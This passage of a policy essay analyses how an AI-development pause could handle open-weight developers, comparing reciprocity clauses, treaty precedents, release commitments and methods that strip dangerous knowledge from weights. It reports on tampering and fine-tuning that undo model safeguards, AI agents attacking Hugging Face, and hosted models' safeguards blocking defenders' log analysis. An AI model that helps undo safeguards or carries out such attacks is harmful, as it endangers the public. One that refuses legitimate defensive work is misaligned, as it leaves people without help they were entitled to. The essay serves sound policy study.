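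The clause should instead use points on a capability scale. On Epoch AI's index, three months of progress at the earlier trend is about 3.5 points. But the margin of error on a single model's score can be three times that size, so close cases would be common, and somebody would have to decide them.

#### A collective releases a model that is a year behind

If Covenant AI's network published a much better successor to Covenant-72B, one year behind the frontier, the universal clause would end the pause. In practice, a pause under that clause would never have begun, because nobody can certify that all the contributors to such networks have stopped. Under the other two clauses, the pause would continue, because the model would be far outside the margin. The companies would still want to know how the network had improved so quickly.

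#### A company releases a model that is two months behind

This already happened in ordinary competition when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The essay *Moonshot's Red Queen*, about the earlier Kimi K3, argues that companies and governments will increasingly have to decide how to act when they expect a capability to be public in two months.

The universal clause fails again. Under the margin clause, the pause continues if Moonshot verifiably stops training, even though the new model is public. If Moonshot keeps training, the companies may resume. Under the tripwire clause, they may resume at once, whether or not Moonshot is willing to stop.

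The margin clause is therefore the only one of the three that gives Moonshot a reason to stop at that point, because stopping keeps its larger rivals from racing ahead again. Under the universal clause, Moonshot's restraint achieves nothing if anybody else continues, and under the tripwire clause it comes too late.

But a pause with the margin clause is harder to start, because every company within three months of the frontier on the first day has to agree before anyone pauses. By Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026, no open-weight company would have been within that margin. By Raschka's count, Moonshot was inside it in early November and just outside it a month later. Whether the leaders need Moonshot's signature could therefore depend on which index they use and which week they sign.

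#### A group is suspected of secret training

The June essay requires other developers to stop "verifiably". If a universal or margin clause includes that word, a suspected group has to show that it has stopped, and until it does, the companies may resume. A rumour about any developer could therefore end a universal pause, but under the margin clause the rumour would have to be about one that could plausibly be near the frontier. A group with 100 H100 chips would need more than four years to repeat Kimi K2.5's training run, so inspectors could dismiss most suspicions about small groups by estimating their computing power.

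The tripwire clause has the opposite weakness, because suspicion alone cannot trigger it. Someone must first produce a model that others can test. If the secret programme is real, the first proof may be a model already ahead of the frontier.

| | Universal clause | Margin clause | Tripwire clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective releases a model a year behind | Collapses, if it ever began | Holds | Holds |
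| Company releases a model two months behind | Collapses | Holds if the company then verifiably stops | Collapses at once |
| Group suspected of secret training | Collapses on suspicion | Collapses if the group could be near the frontier and cannot clear itself | Holds until someone can test a model, which may be too late |
| Who could exploit it | A company that has promised to pause but doesn't want to | A company near the frontier that demands a price for joining; a rival that spreads rumours | A holdout that hides its progress; a paused company that helps a holdout advance |

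Moonshot could use its position under the margin clause to ask for access to better chips in return for joining. Under the tripwire clause, it would do better to train in private and publish only models more than three months behind. That would cost it sales, which a company with investors can't afford for long. A government laboratory could follow this strategy more easily.

Paused companies could also cheat under the tripwire clause. A company that wanted to resume development could sell a holdout generous access to its best model, wait for the holdout to distill it, and then cite the distilled model as grounds for resuming. It could trigger the clause even faster by publishing its own weights, because anyone could then release a slightly modified copy. The clause would have to exclude models derived from those of the paused companies, but that derivation can be hard to trace.

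The size of the margin also determines how long a tripwire pause can last. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It comes within three months of the frontier after 3.8 months, so a three-month margin ends the pause then, with 8.2 months' warning before the follower draws level. A one-month margin lets the pause last 8.2 months but leaves only 3.8 months' warning.

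### Pausing AI-driven research and preventing misuse

All three clauses treat distance from the frontier as the thing that matters. Whether it does depends on the purpose of the pause.

One purpose of a pause is to stop AI systems from improving their successors so fast that people lose control. In their July statement, quoted by Willison, staff ask for tools to pace "automated AI development", and Amodei's first reason for slowing down is AI's growing role in building the next generation. Automated development takes a strong model and a lot of computing power, both to run many copies of the model and to test their ideas. A university department, or a network such as Covenant AI's, has too little computing power to start runaway self-improvement even with the best public model, so its refusal to pause gives the leaders no good reason to resume.

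Moonshot and Alibaba are harder to dismiss, since they have thousands of chips and their own research staff. A margin clause could reasonably ignore any developer with less than a certain amount of computing power, however good its latest model is. But it should cover a company that has a large data centre and someone else's open weights, even if that company has never published anything.

Preventing misuse is different, because a single release can be enough to defeat the effort. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own from start to finish, and at first gave access only to trusted defenders. Less than six months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model had similar abilities.

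The best evidence of what that means in practice is Epoch AI's Firefox study, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into attacks for about $1,000 each, and the attacks worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The whole project cost more than $100,000, and similar attempts on Google Chrome failed.

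GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index, so it would have fallen outside a three-month margin clause and would not have triggered a three-month tripwire. Distance from the frontier is the wrong measure for a pause against misuse, which needs a fixed danger level, such as a score on a hacking test. The pause also has to cover every developer that could publish a model above that level, a group smaller than all open-weight developers but larger than the companies at the frontier.

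An open release at the danger level is also a poor reason for the others to resume. If Z.ai publishes a model that can break into browsers, Anthropic wouldn't remove the danger by training a stronger one. A stronger model could help it find and fix flaws sooner, but giving defenders more access to its existing models might provide much of the same benefit.

The value of a delay also differs between cyberattacks and biological threats. Software companies can repair many flaws in a few months. The Decoder reports that Amodei worries more about biological threats because a sufficiently capable model could help weaponize a virus quickly, while building defences would take years even in the best case. A pause that lasts a year before an open-weight developer catches up might do a lot for browser security but very little for protection against new diseases.

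### Are open developers an excuse?

If a company knows that some developer will refuse to pause, it can promise to pause if everyone else does without expecting to have to do so. Open-weight developers would be a convenient excuse, since there are many of them and nobody can speak for them all. A suspicion that the company made its promise insincerely would be hard to disprove, because sincere and insincere companies would both point to the same holdouts.

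Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that the leading companies do want a slowdown, because it would help them. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A safety pause would also give the companies a convenient public explanation if progress was slowing anyway.

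These suspicions imply opposite aims. Leaders using open developers as an excuse would want conditions that nobody can meet, while leaders trying to hold back competitors would want a slowdown to happen, on terms that suit them. A vague condition would serve either aim, so a company that wanted to be believed could start by making its condition precise.

*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes a different test of sincerity, which is for Amodei to call for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, on the day they release it. Gold expects this to slow the race at real cost to Anthropic. It might, since a company that has to give its product away has less money to train the next one. But the proposal exempts internal models, so companies could keep their best systems private and use them for research, which is what the July statement's signatories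 are worried about. It would also make each new hacking capability available to everyone immediately.

Amodei has answered both suspicions, at least in part. In July he said that protecting companies like Anthropic from open competition "has never been my goal", according to Axios. In November he pointed out that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and said that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices alone, but not that it would pause if the June condition were met, especially as Amodei rejects a pause in the same essay.

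Eyes Above The Waves (2026), a blog, gives a simpler reply to people who think rogue laboratories or China rule out cooperation. It argues that the obstacle is real, but is a reason to work on verification rather than give up. A company that accepted this argument could publish its margin, its chosen index and the name of an independent adjudicator now, before any dispute arises, and a company that refused to do even that could not easily blame open developers.

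### What Beijing and Washington said

Most of the holdouts that could catch up are Chinese companies, so Beijing's view matters more than theirs. Beijing's first response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. In the essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China on pacing, but he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead.

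Two days after the essay appeared, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-run Global Times quoted Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

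These objections seem to be mainly about the terms. The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, and Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for AI governance. So Beijing may be willing to discuss limits, but not if they come with a promise to keep China behind.

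A forum post by alesziegler similarly argues that China might accept a ceiling on capabilities that was the same for both countries, but has little reason to accept permanently lower capabilities than the United States. Freezing all developers at their current capabilities would leave Moonshot and Z.ai behind. A common ceiling would let them catch up before requiring them to stop, much as the trailing firm does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. The agreement would then allow a Chinese release two months behind the frontier, and the leaders would have to accept losing their lead and could not treat the release as a reason to resume.

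President Trump showed no sign of accepting that. The day after Amodei's essay, he played down calls for the government to slow AI development, said the United States was ahead of China, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins". After Trump and Xi met later in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had turned down wider cooperation despite the progress at the summit.

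A hotline could help with suspected secret training, because one government could at least ask the other about it, but it doesn't give Beijing a reason to stop Moonshot. A margin clause wide enough to include Moonshot can't come into force as long as Washington won't offer a deal that Beijing would accept. A tripwire pause could still start without either government, although antitrust law would make it risky for the American companies to agree on one.

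### Outsiders and exits in earlier treaties

Most treaties that have dealt with holdouts did not let one holdout release everyone else from their promises. The most successful example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. This threshold let the parties begin without everyone but protected them from acting almost alone.

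The Protocol then gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that had not. Parties had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it followed the same limits. This exemption would suit an open-weight developer that was willing to stop but unwilling to sign, or a collective in which nobody had the authority to sign. Finke (2026) records in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that 197 parties have ratified the Protocol and none has withdrawn.

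The comparison is imperfect because a model's weights are free to download, so a ban on importing them would be nearly useless. The equivalent of the trade bans would be refusing to sell chips. Ozone damage also adds up gradually. A country that used 5% of the chemicals caused roughly 5% of the harm, so the others' restraint kept most of its value even if that country didn't take part. This is somewhat true of a pause on AI-driven research, because developers with little computing power contribute little to the danger. A pause meant to prevent misuse is more vulnerable to defection, because one release can supply everyone.

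Nuclear treaties provide precedents for both outcomes. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India and Pakistan tested weapons after it came into force, but the other countries did not abandon it. North Korea is the only party that has announced its withdrawal, which many governments do not recognize as valid. But in 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union, partly because of possible missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. None of those potential attackers was a party to the treaty, and all were far weaker than the countries that had signed it. This is the closest precedent for outsiders undoing a promise, and it shows that an outsider can give a party grounds for leaving without being nearly as powerful as that party.

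Finke applies this history to an agreement that limits the computing used to train AI. In the example, China and the NATO countries have signed, but some countries with less capacity have not. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any party could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

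Finke includes the early exit mainly because a country outside the agreement might develop frontier AI, and would omit it if no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so. Even without the exit, a party might still be able to leave, because international law sometimes lets a state withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. An outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties is one of the likelier examples of such a change.

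Unlike the three reciprocity clauses, withdrawal with notice allows only the party that leaves to resume, and only after a wait. The others remain bound unless they give notice themselves, so they have time to persuade it to stay or to put pressure on the outsider. They might all leave in the end, but one nervous company could no longer release its rivals from their promises in a single day.

Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This assumes an outsider that has just obtained the chips and still has to build a data centre for them, but Moonshot already has data centres to train in. If Moonshot were two months behind and moved at half its old pace, it would catch up in four months, just as the notice expired. At its full old pace it would catch up in two, and the departing company would spend the next two months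 behind it. Companies that wanted both a tripwire and a four-month notice period would therefore need a wide margin. In the example based on Gan's model, a one-month margin would be slightly too narrow, while a three-month margin would leave more than twice as long as they need.

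## Arrangements that do not need every developer's signature

A pause can cover open-weight developers without each of them joining it. Governments could bind them by law. Developers could also promise less than a full pause, by withholding only dangerous models or by staying a fixed distance behind the companies that have paused. The pause's organisers could also offer developers something in return for cooperating.

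### States sign for everyone in their territory

Under a treaty like Scher and colleagues' draft, nobody has to sign for a volunteer network, because national law applies the same computing limits to a pseudonymous contributor as to Moonshot. Developers gain only the assurance that their competitors are bound by the same law. States gain more, because Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They also suggest economic sanctions against states that refuse to join. They admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the system would carry some risk of authoritarian abuse.

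A government that signs a pause can bind open developers only if its laws cover them, and recent American proposals mostly leave them out. The White House's voluntary review exempted them at the outset, and Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes two bills with similar gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers, with fines of up to roughly $20 million a day. Nobody can do either with downloaded copies, so the bill covers only hosted models. The FRONTIER Act would add an emergency shutdown power, but its full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. That scheme would not cover a university or a volunteer network, however capable its model was.

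If the United States signed a treaty while such exemptions stood, it would be promising restraint from developers its own law did not restrict. A second problem is that some contributors may live in countries that haven't signed. Suppose a training network has 20 contributors, and 17 of them live in countries that have signed. Their governments can order them to stop, but the other three can carry on with the latest copy of the model. Those three would progress very slowly unless they found new partners, so a treaty can tolerate a few small countries staying outside, but not one with large data centres.

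A narrower treaty might be easier to agree on, such as one that requires testing models for biological weapons risks. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, since preventing them is in China's interest too. States would then have to make developers test models before release, which needs far less inspection than a limit on training.

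### Promises about release only

Developers could also make such a promise themselves. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky describes "if-then commitments", which he helped develop the year before. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay deployment or development until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them.

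A closed company can try to meet both conditions with better safeguards and security. Publishing the weights violates both, because anyone can then download the model and undo its refusal training. An open-weight developer could therefore keep the promise only by not publishing the weights.

It can also restrict development. In Karnofsky's example, a developer that can't secure a dangerous model should not even store it, and would probably have to pause further work once the warning signs appeared. A university whose computers are open to hundreds of students might have to stop training, while Alibaba could continue training privately.

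The commitment is only as reliable as the test. Ideally, testers would give amateurs the model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they made a weapon more often than a control group without the model, but nobody can run that experiment safely. Testers can instead use a pathogen that doesn't spread between humans or, much more cheaply, ask the model questions about biology. Answering these questions is easier than making a weapon, so a model that can't answer them is probably safe, but one that can may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards start when a model comes near the dangerous level. An open-weight developer needs a wider buffer than a closed one because it cannot withdraw the model if somebody later makes it more capable with fine-tuning or better tools.

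Özcan and colleagues would replace the choice between publishing and withholding with several levels of access. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could apply to download it through a verified-access programme, much as they now do for medical data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox without receiving its weights. Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues give a good reason for common thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially helpful to weapon-makers, while DeepSeek openly published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the danger that worried Anthropic, and nobody had agreed on a shared test, which might have cleared R1.

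Developers could still train models and make most of their releases under this scheme, so it suits a pause meant to prevent misuse much better than one meant to slow AI-driven research. Weights shared only with verified users can also leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA models did. Mowshowitz passes on Neil Chowdhury's safer suggestion to let researchers inspect a model's inner workings without putting its weights online. Either arrangement needs money and staff that a small developer may not have.

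Volunteer networks have a more basic problem. In a run like Covenant-72B's, the organiser cannot withhold the weights from participants, because each of them trains a copy of the model. If anyone can join, training the model is close to publishing it, so the network would have to decide whether the model was safe to release before starting to train it.

### A fixed distance behind the frontier

A trailing-distance rule would let open developers train and publish any model that stayed a set distance below the best paused model. The closest published proposals concern companies' internal use of their own models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) mentions the AI Futures Project's idea that only AI models trained at least nine months ago should help with AI research. Its own version is a wait of 10 days, possibly rising to 90, which starts when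 a developer files a digital fingerprint of the weights with an auditor.

If the frontier paused at Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and everyone else had to stay 8 points behind, their ceiling would be 166. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points in early 2026, so a typical leading open-weight company would have to stop on the first day. Covenant AI, whose model performs about as well as one scoring 113, could advance for almost four years at the earlier trend of 14 points a year. If the required distance were 4 points, a company starting 8 points behind could continue for three and a half months at that trend, or seven months at half of it.

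This rule is attractive mainly because a group far behind complies without doing anything. Nobody has to sign on its behalf or inspect its computers, and a university can keep training students on real models. The paused companies gain a lead that lasts as long as the rule holds, so they have less reason to resume.

The distance has to be measured in points, because a lag measured in months grows while the frontier stands still. Even then, a single distance would not suit every skill. Open models trail by longer in hacking than in general ability, and Epoch AI found them about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly. A model could be well below the general ceiling and still be dangerously good at one thing, so the rule would need separate, fixed limits for dangerous skills. Governments have started to measure some of these gaps. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations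 cited a joint US and British assessment that put Kimi K3 around six months behind American models in cyber capabilities.

Measurement error is a bigger difficulty, because a distance of 4 points would be smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. A developer also learns a model's score only by testing it, and would have to stop training early to be sure of staying below the ceiling. Other people can then use post-training to improve the published model. If they could add 3 points, the ceiling for published weights would have to be 3 points lower than for private ones.

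The developers that matter most are also the hardest to persuade to accept the rule. It would keep Moonshot behind its American rivals throughout the pause, and Beijing seems least willing to accept that kind of term.

### Benefits for members

Organisers of a pause could instead reward cooperation. Developers that accepted the limits would get computing power, help with testing or access to stronger models, and would lose these benefits if they exceeded the limits. This would give members without much reputation or revenue at stake a reason to comply.

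Computing power is probably the best thing a sponsor could offer universities and non-profits. At the rents assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.9 million, so a sponsor could give five universities one such run each for the price of a single run like Kimi K2.5's. The sponsor would own the machines and could see what members did on them. Members could still train elsewhere, but few universities could afford to. Moonshot, which could afford it, would want far more than a sponsor is likely to offer.

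Governments may subsidize open-weight developers anyway, and they could attach conditions on testing and release to the money. A post quoted by Mowshowitz reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, met laboratories to discuss how American open models could catch up with China's. However, the purpose of any subsidy would be to speed those developers up.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, meaning protection from liability for those who meet stated conditions. A government could, at little cost, offer this protection only to developers that had tested their models and kept to the pause. It would appeal to Reflection and Arcee, which American customers can sue, but not to an anonymous contributor who doesn't expect to be found.

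Access to stronger models is the most tempting benefit and the riskiest, because a member could distill the model or use it to speed up its own research. Rationing access is feasible. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked for customer-by-customer approval of access to GPT-5.6. The provider could also limit how much each member used the model and prohibit distillation and use for research, but these restrictions would make the benefit less valuable.

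None of these benefits prevents outsiders from using what members publish. Companies that jointly refused to supply non-members would also face antitrust rules on boycotts, so a government would be a safer sponsor than a group of competitors.

### Making published weights less dangerous

Developers would give up less by making promises about releases if they could remove dangerous knowledge from a model and publish the rest. They can't do this reliably yet, but some methods work much better than others.

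Training a model to refuse is the weakest defence, since users can undo it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Stronger defences also often fall short of their developers' claims. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, cites a finding that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Outside testers found that the best defences held for several hundred steps.

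Removing a skill from a finished model doesn't work well either, according to researchers at Reflection, a company that would benefit if it did. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove knowledge of the programming language Perl from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Editing one of its 36 layers removed enough of the skill in all five runs without much damage to the model's Python or Bash. But training on eight examples restored at least half of what each model had lost. In another test, altered models refused all 159 geography questions. When asked yes or no about each of several possible answers instead, they picked the right one 91% of the time if it was among them, compared with 96% for the original model.

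Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start is more durable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in. It filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

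That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data, or perhaps 300 scientific papers. Filtering also looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to questions related to biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi mainly measured how well a model predicted medical text. A model may regain a subject's vocabulary long before it can give useful advice. Until someone tests both defences the same way, a developer should not rely on the larger number.

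Other researchers put the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text always updates the virology module, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time or not at all. Deleting the module removes most of the knowledge. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 versions of the model. The method resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the test allowed an attacker only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more tokens to recover part of the knowledge.

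*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a similar method for models like Kimi K3 that use only some of their parameters at a time. The method steers hazardous material into particular "experts", or sub-networks, and removes those before release. Authorised users get the full model, and everyone else gets the reduced one. This would suit a membership scheme, because a vetted vaccine laboratory could use the virology sub-networks without the public having access to them. The full weights would still need protection from theft.

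All of this evidence comes from small models. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, says that the company has not used the method in any Claude model and that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Hacking is a likely example, since it depends so much on ordinary programming. AI research is even harder to separate, so these methods offer almost nothing to a pause on automated AI development. A developer also has to choose them before pre-training. If it discovers a dangerous capability in a finished model, it can realistically only withhold the weights or start again.

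### The case for leaving open developers free

Including open developers in a pause may do more harm than good. Most of them are too far behind to threaten it, so stopping them adds little safety. They are also the main alternative to the few companies that would hold the world's best models throughout the pause, without having to fear anyone catching up. The open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in July argues that closed models create "single points of failure" and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) adds that every such plan requires somebody to decide who gets access to intelligence, and that nobody has explained why those people would be safer or wiser than everyone else.

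Mowshowitz replies that the usual proposals slow the leading companies and not those behind them, so it makes no sense to accuse supporters of trying to keep competitors from catching up. This reply holds for Amodei's pacing plan but not for a trailing-distance rule, which would protect the leaders' position by design. Mowshowitz also argues that open release could end up reducing people's freedom, because governments would resort to mass surveillance if anyone could run an extremely dangerous model. Withholding the model would avoid the need for that surveillance. This argument depends on models becoming that dangerous, and Mowshowitz concedes that the level at which openness becomes unsafe has proved higher than he expected.

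Losing outside scrutiny is a more practical concern. Because Alibaba and Google had published models, Proud and Fram could examine their internals and show that unlearning fails. Researchers could do similar work on a closed company's computers, but the company would choose who had access and might not welcome a damaging result. A pause would harm this research less than a ban on open models would. Existing open models would remain available, and they would not fall further behind the most advanced models, which would have stopped improving.

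The strongest example of open models helping defenders is the July attack on Hugging Face. Staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruding agents. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they first tried Claude Opus and Fable, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days, and that running the model locally kept the stolen credentials in-house. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission".

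Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion and GLM-5.2 helped to reconstruct it, so some critics overstated the model's role when they said it had saved Hugging Face from OpenAI's strongest model. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. GLM-5.2 was already public, so a pause on new models would not have taken it away. But a scheme that gave stronger models only to defenders who were members would have to approve those defenders before an attack, because they could not wait for approval during one. Small organisations that had never heard of the scheme would have only the public models.

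Universities have done little to create the danger, yet rules like the draft treaty's would burden an ordinary department. Supporters of a strict treaty argue that better algorithms will eventually make small clusters dangerous. That seems a weak reason to have inspectors approve a department's experiments during a pause of a year or two.

Anthropic accepted part of this case in July. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that the company did not sign the open letter and published its response three days later. There, Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology. He wants the pre-release tests to settle the matter for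 each model, and speaks well of proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and academia.

That exemption would resolve most of the universities' complaint and exempt every decentralized group that exists today, but it doesn't address the worry about concentrated power. Critics quoted by The AI Daily Brief accuse Anthropic of appointing itself the judge of which ideas are dangerous. Amodei could reply that he asked for rigorous tests, not for Anthropic to run them. Yet the same test would burden open developers more. A closed company whose model fails can add safeguards and still sell access, but an open-weight company may have to give up the release. This difference is justified to the extent that publication is irreversible, but it also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage. Somebody without a stake in either business should therefore set the pass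 mark.

The position also concerns testing and release, not a pause, so Moonshot could comply fully and keep training while the American companies paused. To prevent that, the organisers would need either Beijing to bind Moonshot or terms that Moonshot found worth accepting.

| Design | Companies that publish weights | Universities and non-profits | Volunteer and token networks | People who modify published models |
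|---|---|---|---|---|
| States sign | Yes, if their own government signs and does not exempt them | Yes, at some cost to ordinary research | Only organisers and contributors in countries that sign | In law, but governments would rarely detect small projects |
| Release promises | Yes, until they publish | Yes, if they can afford testing and security | Hardly, where every participant has a copy | Only for their own unpublished versions |
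| Trailing distance | Yes, but those closest to the frontier have most reason to refuse | Yes; most already comply | Yes, without signing, while they remain far behind | Only through a lower ceiling on the models they start from |
| Membership benefits | Smaller ones such as Reflection and Arcee; probably not Moonshot | Yes, especially through computing power | Organisers, but not anonymous contributors | Identifiable companies such as Cursor |
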